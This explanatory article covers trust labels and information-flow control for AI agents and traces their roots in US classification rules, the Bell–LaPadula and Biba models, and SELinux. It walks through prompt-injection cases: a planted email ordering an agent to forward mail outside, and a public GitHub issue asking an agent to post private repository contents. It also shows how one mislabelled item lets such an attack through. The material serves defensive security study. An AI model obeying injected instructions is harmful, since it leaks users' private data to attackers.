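# Trust-label errors in AI agent security: how they arise, spread and get caught

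## How trust labels protect an AI agent

Trust labels are marks that a security system attaches to the data an AI agent reads and to the tools it uses. A label records whether a piece of text may influence consequential actions, such as sending an email, and who may see the text. Before the agent acts, software outside the AI model checks the labels and blocks any action they forbid. The method comes from information-flow control (IFC), a branch of computer security that Dorothy Denning formalized mathematically in 1976. Researchers and companies have been adapting it to agents since 2024. The method works only if the labels are right. If someone marks a stranger's text as trusted, the software will let that text influence what the agent does.

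### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model take actions as well as answer questions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions such as reading a mailbox or posting a comment, with a description of each. The model cannot run these functions itself, so it writes a request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and its arguments in a fixed format. The surrounding application controls whether the call is carried out. It adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final response.

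Some of the text an agent's tools return was written by strangers, and in a prompt injection an attacker plants instructions in that text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model follows it, the agent sends the message using the user's own permissions.

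Models are vulnerable to this because they have no separate channel for instructions. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of tokens, which are short pieces of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, contrasts this with older systems. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it. A database can receive a query separately from the user's input, so text typed into a web form doesn't run as a command.

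Developers have tried to recreate that boundary for language models by marking untrusted text with delimiters and training models to ignore instructions inside them. These measures lower the success rate of known attacks, but persistent attackers have kept getting around them, and the position paper conjectures that they always will. Even if that conjecture is wrong, developers have reason to look for protection elsewhere, because the model has to be wrong only once, as Microsoft points out in the documentation of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers also can't simply forbid the model to follow any instructions it reads, since a useful agent often has to follow some of them, such as those in the manual of a service it needs.

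### Labelling, propagating, checking

IFC checks an agent's tool calls outside the model, which remains as fallible as before. Microsoft's post for developers, *Information-flow control*, describes a procedure in which every piece of data that enters the agent has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private, or a list of permitted readers). The software carries these labels over to anything new the agent derives from the data. Before each tool call, a policy engine, which holds the rules, compares the labels with what the tool would do, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

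When the software carries labels over from a language model's input to its output, it has to assume that everything the model writes depends on everything in its context, meaning all the text it has received so far. Tracing which parts of the input the model used for a given sentence is still an open research problem. A single untrusted email can therefore make the rest of the session untrusted. This starts label creep, the steady rise of labels towards the most restrictive value.

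Costa and colleagues state the rules as algebra. Labels form a lattice: a set with a partial order ⊑, where a ⊑ b means that b is at least as restrictive as a, and with a join a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The simplest lattices have two values each:

- Integrity: trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.
- Confidentiality: public ⊑ private, so public ⊔ private = private.

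"Untrusted" counts as the higher value because labels are ordered by how restricted the data is. Trusted data can flow into an untrusted place without harm, but the system should stop untrusted data from flowing into a trusted one.

An agent needs both kinds of label at once, so the paper takes the product of the two lattices. Each label becomes a pair, and the join works on each half separately:

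(i₁, c₁) ⊔ (i₂, c₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, c₁ ⊔ c₂)

That makes four labels. The bottom label, (trusted, public), restricts nothing, and the top label is (untrusted, private). The other two, (untrusted, public) and (trusted, private), are incomparable because each is stricter than the other in one half of the pair, and their join is the top label.

Microsoft's leading example is an attack on an agent that uses GitHub. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and outsiders can open an issue (a bug report or a request) in a public one. The agent works for an employee who also has access to a private repository. An attacker opens an issue in the public repository, asking the agent to add a comment containing information from the private one. The agent reads the issue, fetches a file from the private repository and prepares to post its contents where anyone can see them.

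| Event | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards | Posting publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets the task | trusted, public | trusted, public | allowed |
| The agent reads the public issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | allowed |
| The agent reads the private file | trusted, private | untrusted, private | barred |

The policy bars public posting from any context labeled (untrusted, private), even if the model notices nothing suspicious. Researchers demonstrated the attack on coding assistants in 2025, and *GitLost*, by Levi at the security company Noma, reports the same pattern in a newer GitHub product.

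Confidentiality labels can be finer than public and private. In the readers lattice a label is the set of people who may see the data, and the join is the intersection of the sets, because only someone entitled to read every source may read what the agent made from them. Microsoft illustrates this with a mailbox and no attacker at all. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet entitled to them, has written too. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes carries the label

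{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. Had Priya copied Marco in, her message would have carried the label {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could have gone out. Integrity has a mirror image of this scheme, in which a label lists everyone who could have written the data and the join is the union.

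### What FIDES guarantees and what it assumes

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft used this algebra to build FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a planner, which is the part of an agent that chooses the next step. FIDES relies mainly on two policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second, a confidentiality policy, allows data to leave through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who reads the channel is on the data's list of permitted readers. The confidentiality policy does not prevent prompt injection by itself, but it limits the damage, because even a hijacked agent cannot send the data to someone the label excludes.

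The formal guarantee for confidentiality is called explicit secrecy. It means that the agent's steps themselves never move secret data into a place an outsider can read. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the data the tools can reach, which agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. Let g be the combined effect on that data of a sequence of steps the agent takes. Explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public.

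The property does not cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent reads a confidential forecast, then looks up one public website if sales are rising and another if they are falling. Anyone who can watch the lookups learns which way sales are going, even though the agent never sent out any figures. The model also leaves out the timing and length of network messages. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out leaks through the choice of steps, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after the agent had read anything secret.

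The FIDES proof rests on several assumptions and does not show that the labels are correct. FIDES treats the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the models as trusted, and assumes that an attacker controls only the data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. It also assumes that the initial labels already exist or that the software can infer them. For example, Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system might relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after it passes a prompt-injection detector, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

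The experiments also relied on correct labels. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without label checks carried out 152 injected attacks, while no planner in the comparison carried out any with the checks on. But AgentDojo comes without labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets. They did this to get a clear baseline, and it ensured that no field used in an attack could be labelled "trusted". The result is strong evidence that enforcement works when the labels are right, but the experiments did not measure how often a developer who had not seen the attacks would have labelled those fields correctly.

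These checks make the ordinary agent much less useful, even when there is no attack. With them on, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%. In most cases, the task failed because the agent had read untrusted content, and its context was then no longer trusted enough for consequential actions.

### A second model for untrusted text

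One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. The developer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM (large language model) pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools without ever reading untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model that has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can affect only the text that model writes.

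Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner calls the mail tool, and the software stores the emails in a variable, giving the planner only the variable's name. The planner then calls the quarantined model to summarise the emails. The summary goes into another variable, and the planner passes that variable's name to the messaging tool. The planner therefore selects the tool and the recipient without receiving any text written by outsiders. An attacker could still corrupt the summary, for example by planting an instruction to leave it blank, unless a stricter policy requires the message text to be trusted too.

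FIDES refines the pattern by hiding only the data that would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planner still has access to the rest. If the next step depends on hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then allow the answer to be used in a consequential action, on the grounds that one bit is too little to carry an attacker's instructions. Accepting the answer is an endorsement, a deliberate increase in trust, so someone has to decide that it is safe to act on. With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and the gap doubled with the reasoning model o1. The ordinary agent did better on travel tasks, where many tools could run in an untrusted context anyway.

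CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes the separation stricter. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that writes a plan from the user's request and a quarantined model that processes untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and applies the security policies before every tool call. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). If an attacker puts a different recipient's address into a retrieved document, the interpreter can trace the address to that document and block confidential data from being sent there. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo.

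Both systems track origin automatically, but origin alone doesn't establish whether a source deserves trust, so a person or a rule has to determine that.

### Labels for tools

Most agents get their tools from other people's software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting an agent's application, the host, to servers that offer tools. MCP has no agreed format for trust labels. Microsoft's prototypes put the labels in a general-purpose metadata field that MCP allows on tool calls and results, and a host that does not support the labels can ignore them.

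When a server sends no labels, Microsoft suggests falling back on tool annotations. These are optional hints that a server provides about its own tools. The MCP specification defines four true-or-false annotations, each with a default that applies if the server omits it.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, beyond merely adding | true |
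| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open set of outside parties, such as the web | true |

The defaults are cautious. A host that applies them assumes that a tool without annotations writes data, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with external systems.

Microsoft shows how a host could turn the hints into policy. The host could always allow a read-only tool that stays within a closed system. If a read-only tool reaches outside that system, the host could allow it only when all the arguments are public, because even a web search, which changes nothing, sends the search terms to an outside party. The host would send destructive tools to the user for review. It could also infer labels for results, marking those from open-world tools as untrusted and those from tools that require a login as private.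 All of these rules depend on the server's description of itself, so a tool wrongly marked "read-only" and "closed" would pass without any check.

### What GitHub and Microsoft have released

GitHub has the most developed labelling rules. By default, they treat content in public repositories as untrusted and content in private ones as trusted, because outsiders can get text into a public repository by proposing a change, while only collaborators can add to a private one. The documentation of GitHub's labelling code on pkg.go.dev lists exceptions. Published releases are trusted even in a public repository, because only people with write access can make them. Draft releases in a public repository are private. Logs from automated runs are untrusted in every repository, since they repeat text from many sources.

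The published accounts conflict on whether issues from private repositories are trusted. Microsoft's post describes both files and issues from these repositories as trusted. The code documentation treats their files and commits as trusted but marks issue text as untrusted in every repository, because attackers can control it. An agent that has read only a private issue would therefore hold the label (trusted, private) under Microsoft's post and (untrusted, private) under the documentation. Only the second label bars it from posting publicly.

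Microsoft and GitHub have released these labels as experimental features that developers must switch on. GitHub's MCP server sends them only when the host's configuration enables them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, checks them only when an experimental flag is on, and only for some of that server's tools. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes an experimental version of FIDES that works only in Python.

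GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub's automation service from instructions in plain English. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 11 June, and Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the full release followed on 28 October, on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans. The product grades content by its author's standing and by whether a maintainer has accepted it, and removes anything below a set grade before the agent sees it. GitHub applies this filter by default in public repositories but not in private ones. In public repositories, the filter generally removes content from outsiders unless a maintainer has merged or approved it.

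The filter enforces only the integrity half of the scheme. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the system tracks the secrecy of data but does not yet enforce it, so the filter cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another. In the example of the public issue and the private file, protection would depend on keeping the attacker's issue away from the agent, but an agent that sorts strangers' issues has to read them. Other safeguards include a network firewall and limits on what the agent can write. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the read-only defaults and separate write jobs do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, so much of the protection depends on how each team configures its workflows.

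### Permissive and restrictive errors

A trust label can be wrong in two ways. A permissive error allows more than it should, such as labeling text "trusted" when an outsider can write it. A restrictive error allows less than it should, such as labeling the user's own file "untrusted". The corresponding government terms are underclassification and overclassification.

In the GitHub example, one permissive error is enough to let the attack through. If the public issue is labeled "trusted", the agent's context becomes (trusted, private). A policy that bars only (untrusted, private) then allows the post, on the assumption that the user intended any release from a trusted context. If the private file is labeled "public", the context becomes (untrusted, public), and the post is also allowed. Agent Framework lets developers set a stricter rule that blocks all private data from a tool that posts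 publicly. That rule would stop the attack if the issue were mislabeled, but not if the file were.

A single label can also be too strict about integrity and too lax about confidentiality. When a tool's output has no label, Agent Framework treats it as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this default as failing closed, which is true of integrity but not of confidentiality. For example, a developer might forget to label a tool that reads an internal database and whose output should be (trusted, private). The default would then needlessly stop the agent from acting on the data, and none of the limits on where private information may go would apply to it.

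*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places labels in the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for any of the guarantees to hold. The policy engine cannot independently check whether a label is correct. Users tend to notice when a label is too restrictive, because the agent stops or asks for permission. GitHub's filter also logs each item it removes, so a maintainer can review it. An item that passes because its label is too permissive produces no such entry, and the agent continues working.

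## Security labels in government, on paper and in computers

Trust labels descend from the markings on secret documents. American officials have long stamped papers with a level of secrecy, and people who draw on those papers copy the level onto the new documents they write. In the 1970s, researchers working for the US Air Force turned this practice into mathematical rules that a computer could enforce.

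### Original classification

President Obama signed *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for American secrets, in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, publishes the order. It was still in force in August 2025, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

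Under the order, an official may mark information Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information should be classified. Only the president, the vice president, and agency heads and other officials whom the president designates may make this decision, unless they delegate the power in writing. ISOO counted 1,661 such delegations in fiscal 2024. Its *Report to the President 2004* listed 4,007 original classifiers.

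Before classifying information, the official must find that the government owns or controls it and that it belongs to one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, the official must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one. An engineer who writes something that seems secret but has no authority to classify it must protect the text and send it to an agency that does, which then has 30 days to decide.

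The official marks the document with its classification level, the official's name or identifier, the reason for secrecy, and the date or event that will end the secrecy. If the official can't determine an earlier date, the secrecy normally lasts ten years and can last up to 25.

### Derivative classification and portion marking

A few thousand officials can't rule on every document the government produces, so they write classification guides. A guide breaks a subject into elements and sets each one's classification level and how long it stays classified. For instance, a guide might classify a radar's maximum range as Secret and leave the radar's weight unclassified.

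People who then quote, paraphrase or summarize classified information, or who apply a classification guide, are doing derivative classification. They do not need original classification authority. The order requires them to respect the original decision, carry its markings into the new document, and put their own name or identifier on that document. If they use several sources, they must list them all and use the longest period of secrecy among them. Photocopying does not count as derivative classification.

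The order also requires portion marking, so each classified document must show which parts are classified, and at what level, and which are not. Suppose a report has a paragraph about a ship's visit to a port, marked (U) for unclassified, and another about its sonar, marked (S) for Secret. The report as a whole is Secret, by the same logic as the join in a label lattice. But a writer who later quotes only the first paragraph can leave the new document unclassified. Without the portion marks, the writer would have to treat both paragraphs as Secret or find someone who knew that the first was unclassified.

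Sometimes the join is too permissive. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. For example, a list of routine fuel deliveries might show where a military unit is heading. The most restrictive label among the inputs is still "unclassified", so no rule for combining labels would catch this, and a person has to notice it.

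### How much of classification is copying

In fiscal 2014, agencies made 46,800 original classification decisions and 77,515,636 derivative ones, or about 1,650 derivative decisions for each original one, according to government figures reproduced in Price (2015), *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*. For fiscal 2016, ISOO's *Report to the President* gives 39,240 original and 55,206,368 derivative decisions. ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* shows original decisions rising again while derivative ones fell.

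| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15,294,087 | 44 |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77,515,636 | 1,656 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 | 1,407 |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49,441,512 | 845 |

These ratios do not measure how many documents each original decision affects. People classifying documents in 2014 also copied from guides and sources written in earlier years, and the decisions made in 2014 affected later documents. The rise since 2004 partly reflects a change in counting, because in 2009 ISOO told agencies to include email and other electronic material.

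The figures for original decisions are also more reliable, because few people make these decisions and agencies can track them fairly closely. Agencies estimate derivative decisions from samples, and ISOO said in its 2017 report that it found these estimates increasingly hard to verify. Even an accurate count can overstate how much new material there is. One agency inspected in fiscal 2024 had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but ISOO's inspectors found that most were replies to emails or forwarded emails.

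ISOO then stopped collecting the figures. *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (Bradley, 2018) suspended the form agencies had used to report them, as a first step towards a more accurate method. In ISOO's *2019 Report to the President*, Bradley, the office's director, announced the end of all "outdated and ineffective" data collections and promised a new questionnaire. ISOO (2020) put the questionnaire off for a year because of the pandemic and waived the old form again. Agencies finished answering the new questionnaire in early 2022, according to ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023). Neither that report nor the one for fiscal 2024 has a section on the number of derivative decisions, so the 2017 figures appear to be the last government-wide count.

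The estimates are too uncertain for the exact ratios to mean much, but derivative decisions far outnumbered original ones. Even if agencies had overestimated derivative decisions tenfold in 2014, there would have been more than 160 for every original decision.

### How one wrong decision reaches many documents

A derivative classifier who copies a wrong level has followed the rules. Suppose an official wrongly classifies a radar's range as Secret, though the manufacturer has already published it. An analyst cites the range in a report and marks the paragraph Secret, as the order requires. A colleague summarizes the report for a briefing and copies the mark. The colleague may never have seen the original decision and may know only that the source was marked Secret. If the official later corrects the mistake, the report and the briefing keep their old markings until someone finds them, for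 example by using the list of sources to trace the error.

A faulty guide does the same on a larger scale, because many people consult it directly. ISOO counted 2,154 active guides after a review in 2017. If every derivative decision that year had used a guide, each guide would have been used for about 23,000 decisions on average. The real number is lower, because many people copy from source documents instead.

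Vague guides also lead to inconsistent marking. If a guide lists only "sensitive performance data" as Secret, one engineer will mark the radar's weight Secret and another will not. In 2019 ISOO found guides that were too vague to support uniform derivative decisions, and it began inspecting samples of them. In fiscal 2022 it examined 66 guides, about 3 percent of the total, and found that 35 percent of those did not properly specify the level for each element of information. ISOO warned that deficient guides cause improperly classified information to proliferate.

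Two years later, ISOO inspectors looked at nine guides from three agencies and found something wrong with eight. Some of the faults were formal, such as a missing signature, but three guides gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. Nine guides are too few to estimate how common such faults were across the government, and ISOO had not chosen them at random. At another agency, the guide met the requirements, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed knew that it existed.

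A guide entry that is too broad leads people to restrict harmless information, while a missing entry may lead them to leave a real secret unmarked. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has tried to reduce both kinds of error by merging its separate guides into one searchable guide. Each entry gives the reason the information needs protection, the harm disclosure could do, and a way to discuss the subject without revealing anything classified. Users also have a quick way to request changes. ISOO has recommended the guide as a model but has not published a comparison of error rates before and after the merger.

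### What classifiers stand to lose

The order formally treats both kinds of error as misconduct. Officials can face a reprimand, suspension without pay or dismissal if they knowingly, willfully or negligently disclose properly classified information. They can face the same penalties for classifying information in violation of the order. An agency must also withdraw the classification authority of anyone who shows reckless disregard or a pattern of error in applying the standards.

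In practice, classifiers risk far more by marking too little than by marking too much. A person who discloses defence secrets can go to prison for up to ten years under the Espionage Act, and no comparable criminal law punishes overclassification. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), by Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro of the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that classifiers have many reasons to mark too much and almost none to mark less. An employee who leaves a secret unmarked may cause a leak that investigators trace back to them, while one who marks a harmless memo Secret makes it less useful to other people, who will probably never find out what they missed. Agencies, rather than the person choosing the label, pay for security classification, which ISOO estimated cost the government $18.39 billion in fiscal 2017.

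The order tries to correct this by requiring agencies to rate staff on how well they handle classification, if it is a significant part of their work. In 2019 ISOO reported that many agencies still had no such rating, and called the level of compliance unacceptable. Congress also tried, with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The act allows agency heads to consider accurate classification when they award cash bonuses, but does not require it.

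The order also encourages readers of classified documents to challenge markings they believe are too high or too low, and it forbids retaliation. Yet agencies reported only 721 formal challenges in fiscal 2017, a year with some 49 million derivative classification decisions. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of the challenges, and six of the largest intelligence agencies together accounted for three. The low number could mean that most markings are right, or that people settle their disagreements informally. But readers gain little by contesting the label on a document they can already see, and the people who would benefit from a lower label usually can't see the document.

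The guidance itself can also be too cautious, so that reviewers who follow it correctly keep information secret for longer than necessary. Reviewers who decide whether to release old records scored well in ISOO's assessments, yet they released only 55 percent of the pages they examined under the automatic declassification programme in fiscal 2017. ISOO concluded that they were probably applying the guidance correctly and that the guidance was too averse to risk.

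### The Bell–LaPadula rules for secrecy

By the early 1970s, many people could use one computer at the same time, and the US Air Force wanted users with different clearances to share a machine. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the non-profit MITRE Corporation, worked out rules for this and collected them in *Secure Computer System: Unified Exposition and Multics Interpretation* (1976).

Their model consists of subjects, which are programs running on behalf of users, and objects, such as files. Each has a security level made up of a classification c and a set K of categories, such as {nuclear} or {NATO}. One level dominates another, (c₁, K₁) over (c₂, K₂), when

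c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂

Secret with {nuclear, NATO} therefore dominates Confidential with {NATO}. Secret with {nuclear} and Top Secret with {NATO} are incomparable, because neither set of categories contains the other. The model has two mandatory rules:

- **No read up** (the simple security property): a subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's.
- **No write down** (the *-property, or "star property"): a subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's current level.

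Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance unknowingly runs a program that an enemy has tampered with. The program opens a Secret file and tries to copy it into an unclassified one. The first rule allows the program to read the file, since the analyst has the clearance. The second rule blocks the copying, so the enemy gains nothing. But the second rule also prevents the analyst from writing a harmless unclassified memo in the same session. The model therefore lets people work at a current level below their full clearance.

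Bell and LaPadula described the computer at any moment by its state, which includes a list of who currently has access to what and a function f that gives every subject and object its level. A state is secure if all current accesses obey the rules. They also proved by induction that if the system starts in a secure state, and no step leaves it with an access that breaks the rules, every state it can reach is secure. They called this result the Basic Security Theorem.

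The proof takes f as given. If a clerk stores a war plan and sets f(plan) = Unclassified, a user with no clearance can open it without breaking either rule, and the state still meets the definition of secure. The theorem shows that the machine applies labels consistently, but nothing in the model checks whether a label fits the file's contents.

John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory took this to an extreme in *Reasoning about Security Models* (1987). McLean imagined a System Z in which the computer responds to any request for access by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level and then granting the request. Everyone can read everything, yet each state satisfies the theorem's definition of security. McLean argued that a definition covering only individual states places too few limits on how the labels may change.

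A common remedy is tranquility, a restriction on changing labels. Strong tranquility forbids any change while the system is running, while weak tranquility allows changes that don't violate the security policy. The weak form allows high-water-mark systems, in which a program's level rises to match what it reads. Either version would rule out System Z, but neither helps with a label that was wrong from the beginning. Strong tranquility would even preserve the clerk's mistake until an administrator corrected it outside normal operation.

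### Biba's rules for integrity

The Bell–LaPadula rules allow a user with no clearance to add false figures to a Secret file, because writing upwards reveals no secrets. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this problem in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba gave each subject and object an integrity level, with the most trustworthy at the top. Biba's best-known policy, strict integrity, reverses the Bell–LaPadula rules.

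| | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (strict integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | No read up: a Secret program may not read a Top Secret file | No read down: a high-integrity program may not read a low-integrity file |
| Writing | No write down: a Secret program may not write to an unclassified file | No write up: a low-integrity program may not write to a high-integrity file |

A payroll program with high integrity could not read a spreadsheet downloaded from the web, and a web browser with low integrity could not change the payroll file. A further rule stops the browser from calling a more trusted program to make the change.

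A system needs separate labels for secrecy and integrity. If it used the same levels for both, programs could read and write only at their own level. The paired labels described earlier keep the two separate, with Biba's scale reversed so that both halves follow the same rules.

Biba's rules have a guarantee of their own. Write i(x) for the integrity level of x, and suppose that information passes from object o₁ to subject s₁, then to object o₂, and so on until it reaches oₙ₊₁. Each time a subject reads, the rules require i(sₖ) ≤ i(oₖ), and each time it writes they require i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(sₖ). Chaining these together gives

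i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(sₙ) ≤ i(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ i(s₁) ≤ i(o₁)

Information can therefore never reach an object with a higher integrity level than the object it came from. However, this guarantee applies to the levels people have assigned, which may not match the true quality of the information. If someone gives the downloaded spreadsheet a high level, the payroll program can read it and copy its contents into the payroll file without violating any inequality.

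American document classification has no counterpart to Biba's integrity labels. Executive Order 13526 defines integrity only as the state of information that nobody has modified or destroyed since it left its source, so a false report has integrity if it arrives intact. The published figures on classification therefore concern confidentiality labels, and there is no comparable national record of how often officials misjudge whether a source deserves trust.

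### The Orange Book's rules for labels

The US Defense Department turned these ideas into a standard for evaluating commercial computer systems. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (TCSEC), which most people know as the Orange Book from the colour of its cover, reached its final form in December 1985. It ranks systems from class D, the weakest, to class A1. Mandatory access control, in which users cannot override the labels, begins at class B1. A B1 system has to do the following:

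- Keep a sensitivity label for every subject and storage object under its control, including processes, files and devices, and use those labels to decide who gets access.
- Ask an authorized user for the level of any unlabelled data that it imports, and be able to record the answer in an audit log.
- Send the correct label along with any data that it exports through a channel carrying several levels. A channel or device limited to one level needs no separate labels, because an authorized user sets the level for everything that passes through it.
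- Print the label at the top and bottom of each page by default, and be able to log any decision to override it.

Class B2 extends labels to every resource that ordinary programs can reach directly or indirectly. The system must also immediately notify users at a terminal when their security level changes during a session.

The Orange Book requires accurate labels, but a computer can meet only part of that requirement. It can store a label safely, prevent ordinary users from changing it, and make sure the printed label matches the stored one, but it can't determine whether a user who typed "Confidential" should have typed "Secret". The audit log records who chose the label, which helps an investigator once somebody suspects a mistake.

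In *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* (1984), Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean explicitly listed the assumption that users enter the correct classification when they write, edit or reclassify information. Their model treated a message as a container whose paragraphs could have different levels, as in a portion-marked document. They argued that the Bell–LaPadula model suited such documents poorly because it gave each object a single level.

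### Trusted subjects

Strict rules against writing to lower levels would stop some ordinary and necessary work. John Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) gives the example of a print spooler, the program that collects files waiting for the printer. The spooler has to read files at every level, so it must run at the highest one. After printing an unclassified file, it should delete its temporary copy, but deleting counts as writing, and the copy is at a lower level. If the spooler follows the *-property, it cannot delete these copies, and they slowly fill the disk.

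Bell and LaPadula had already provided for such cases by exempting trusted subjects from the *-property. Trusted subjects are programs that could move information downwards but that someone has judged will not do so improperly. Besides spoolers, typical examples are backup software and the tools officers use to release a cleaned-up version of a secret report. These release tools have to break the rule because their job is declassification.

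With these exemptions, developers cannot show that the system is secure by checking only the component that enforces the labels. They also have to show that every trusted program uses its privilege correctly. Rushby objected that the verification methods of the time gave little help with checking trusted programs, and proposed dividing systems into isolated parts so that each could have its own, more suitable rules.

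"Trusted subject" is also a label, and it can be wrong. An administrator who exempts a flawed spooler makes a permissive error that affects every file the spooler can read. Even if those files are all labeled correctly, the program could still copy a secret into a public place.

### Mislabelled files in SELinux

Mandatory access control later spread well beyond the military. The US National Security Agency released SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) in 2000, and many versions of Linux now include it. Its main mechanism, type enforcement, assigns a type to every process and file instead of ranking information by level. A policy lists which types of process may use which types of file. The policy usually comes with the operating system, but the labels on individual files depend on what happens on each machine.

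Moving a file is a common way to get its label wrong. A new file normally takes its type from the directory where it is created, so a web page written in a user's home directory has the type `user_home_t`. If the user copies the page into the web server's directory, the system creates a new file there with the type `httpd_sys_content_t`, which the server may read. If the user moves the page instead, it normally keeps its old type, and the standard policy stops the server from reading it even though its ordinary permissions are correct.

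This is a restrictive error, and someone usually notices it quickly because the website doesn't work. SELinux also logs the refusal. The SELinux guide from Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, lists labelling problems first among the top three causes of trouble. Administrators can run `restorecon`, which looks up the expected type for a file's location and resets the label to match.

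The same behaviour can produce a permissive error. If an administrator creates a file of passwords in the web directory and then moves it somewhere private, the file can keep the type that allows the web server to read it. Other permissions may still keep the server out, but the label no longer does. Nothing fails, and by default SELinux logs only the requests it refuses. Running `restorecon` would fix the label, because the file's type doesn't match its new location. It would not help if the administrator had left the passwords in the web directory, because the type would match the location and `restorecon` doesn't check what a file contains.

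SELinux also has an optional policy with Bell–LaPadula levels, which still allows trusted subjects. Policy writers can exempt a type of process from the usual limits, for example by letting it write to files at all levels.

Other systems assign labels from the recorded history of a file, and gaps in that record can cause errors too. *Attack Analysis Results for Adversarial Engagement 1* (Eshete, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2016) describes two such systems, which teams in Chicago and at Stony Brook built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to detect intrusions. Both systems tagged programs and data for integrity and confidentiality, passed the tags along as information moved, and raised an alarm when, for example, a program ran untrusted code. Some activity records the Chicago team received had no network address, so the team cautiously treated those connections as untrusted, which increased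 the number of false alarms.

The Stony Brook team faced the opposite risk. If the records did not show where a file's contents had come from, the file could get the wrong tag, and a malicious program might look harmless. The team therefore added a backup rule that raised an alarm whenever the computer ran a file that a program had written earlier in the recording, regardless of the file's tag. The rule could catch an attack that the tags missed, but it would also flag newly installed legitimate software.

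## What audits of classified documents found

A computer that enforces labels cannot check whether they are correct, so the US government has people reread samples of its classified documents. The published results vary widely. Inspectors found no overclassification in 1,461 documents at two military commands in 1991. In 2015, CIA reviewers found that 87 percent of the documents they sampled lacked portion marks. The reviewers often counted different faults and chose their documents in different ways.

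### Who checks the labels

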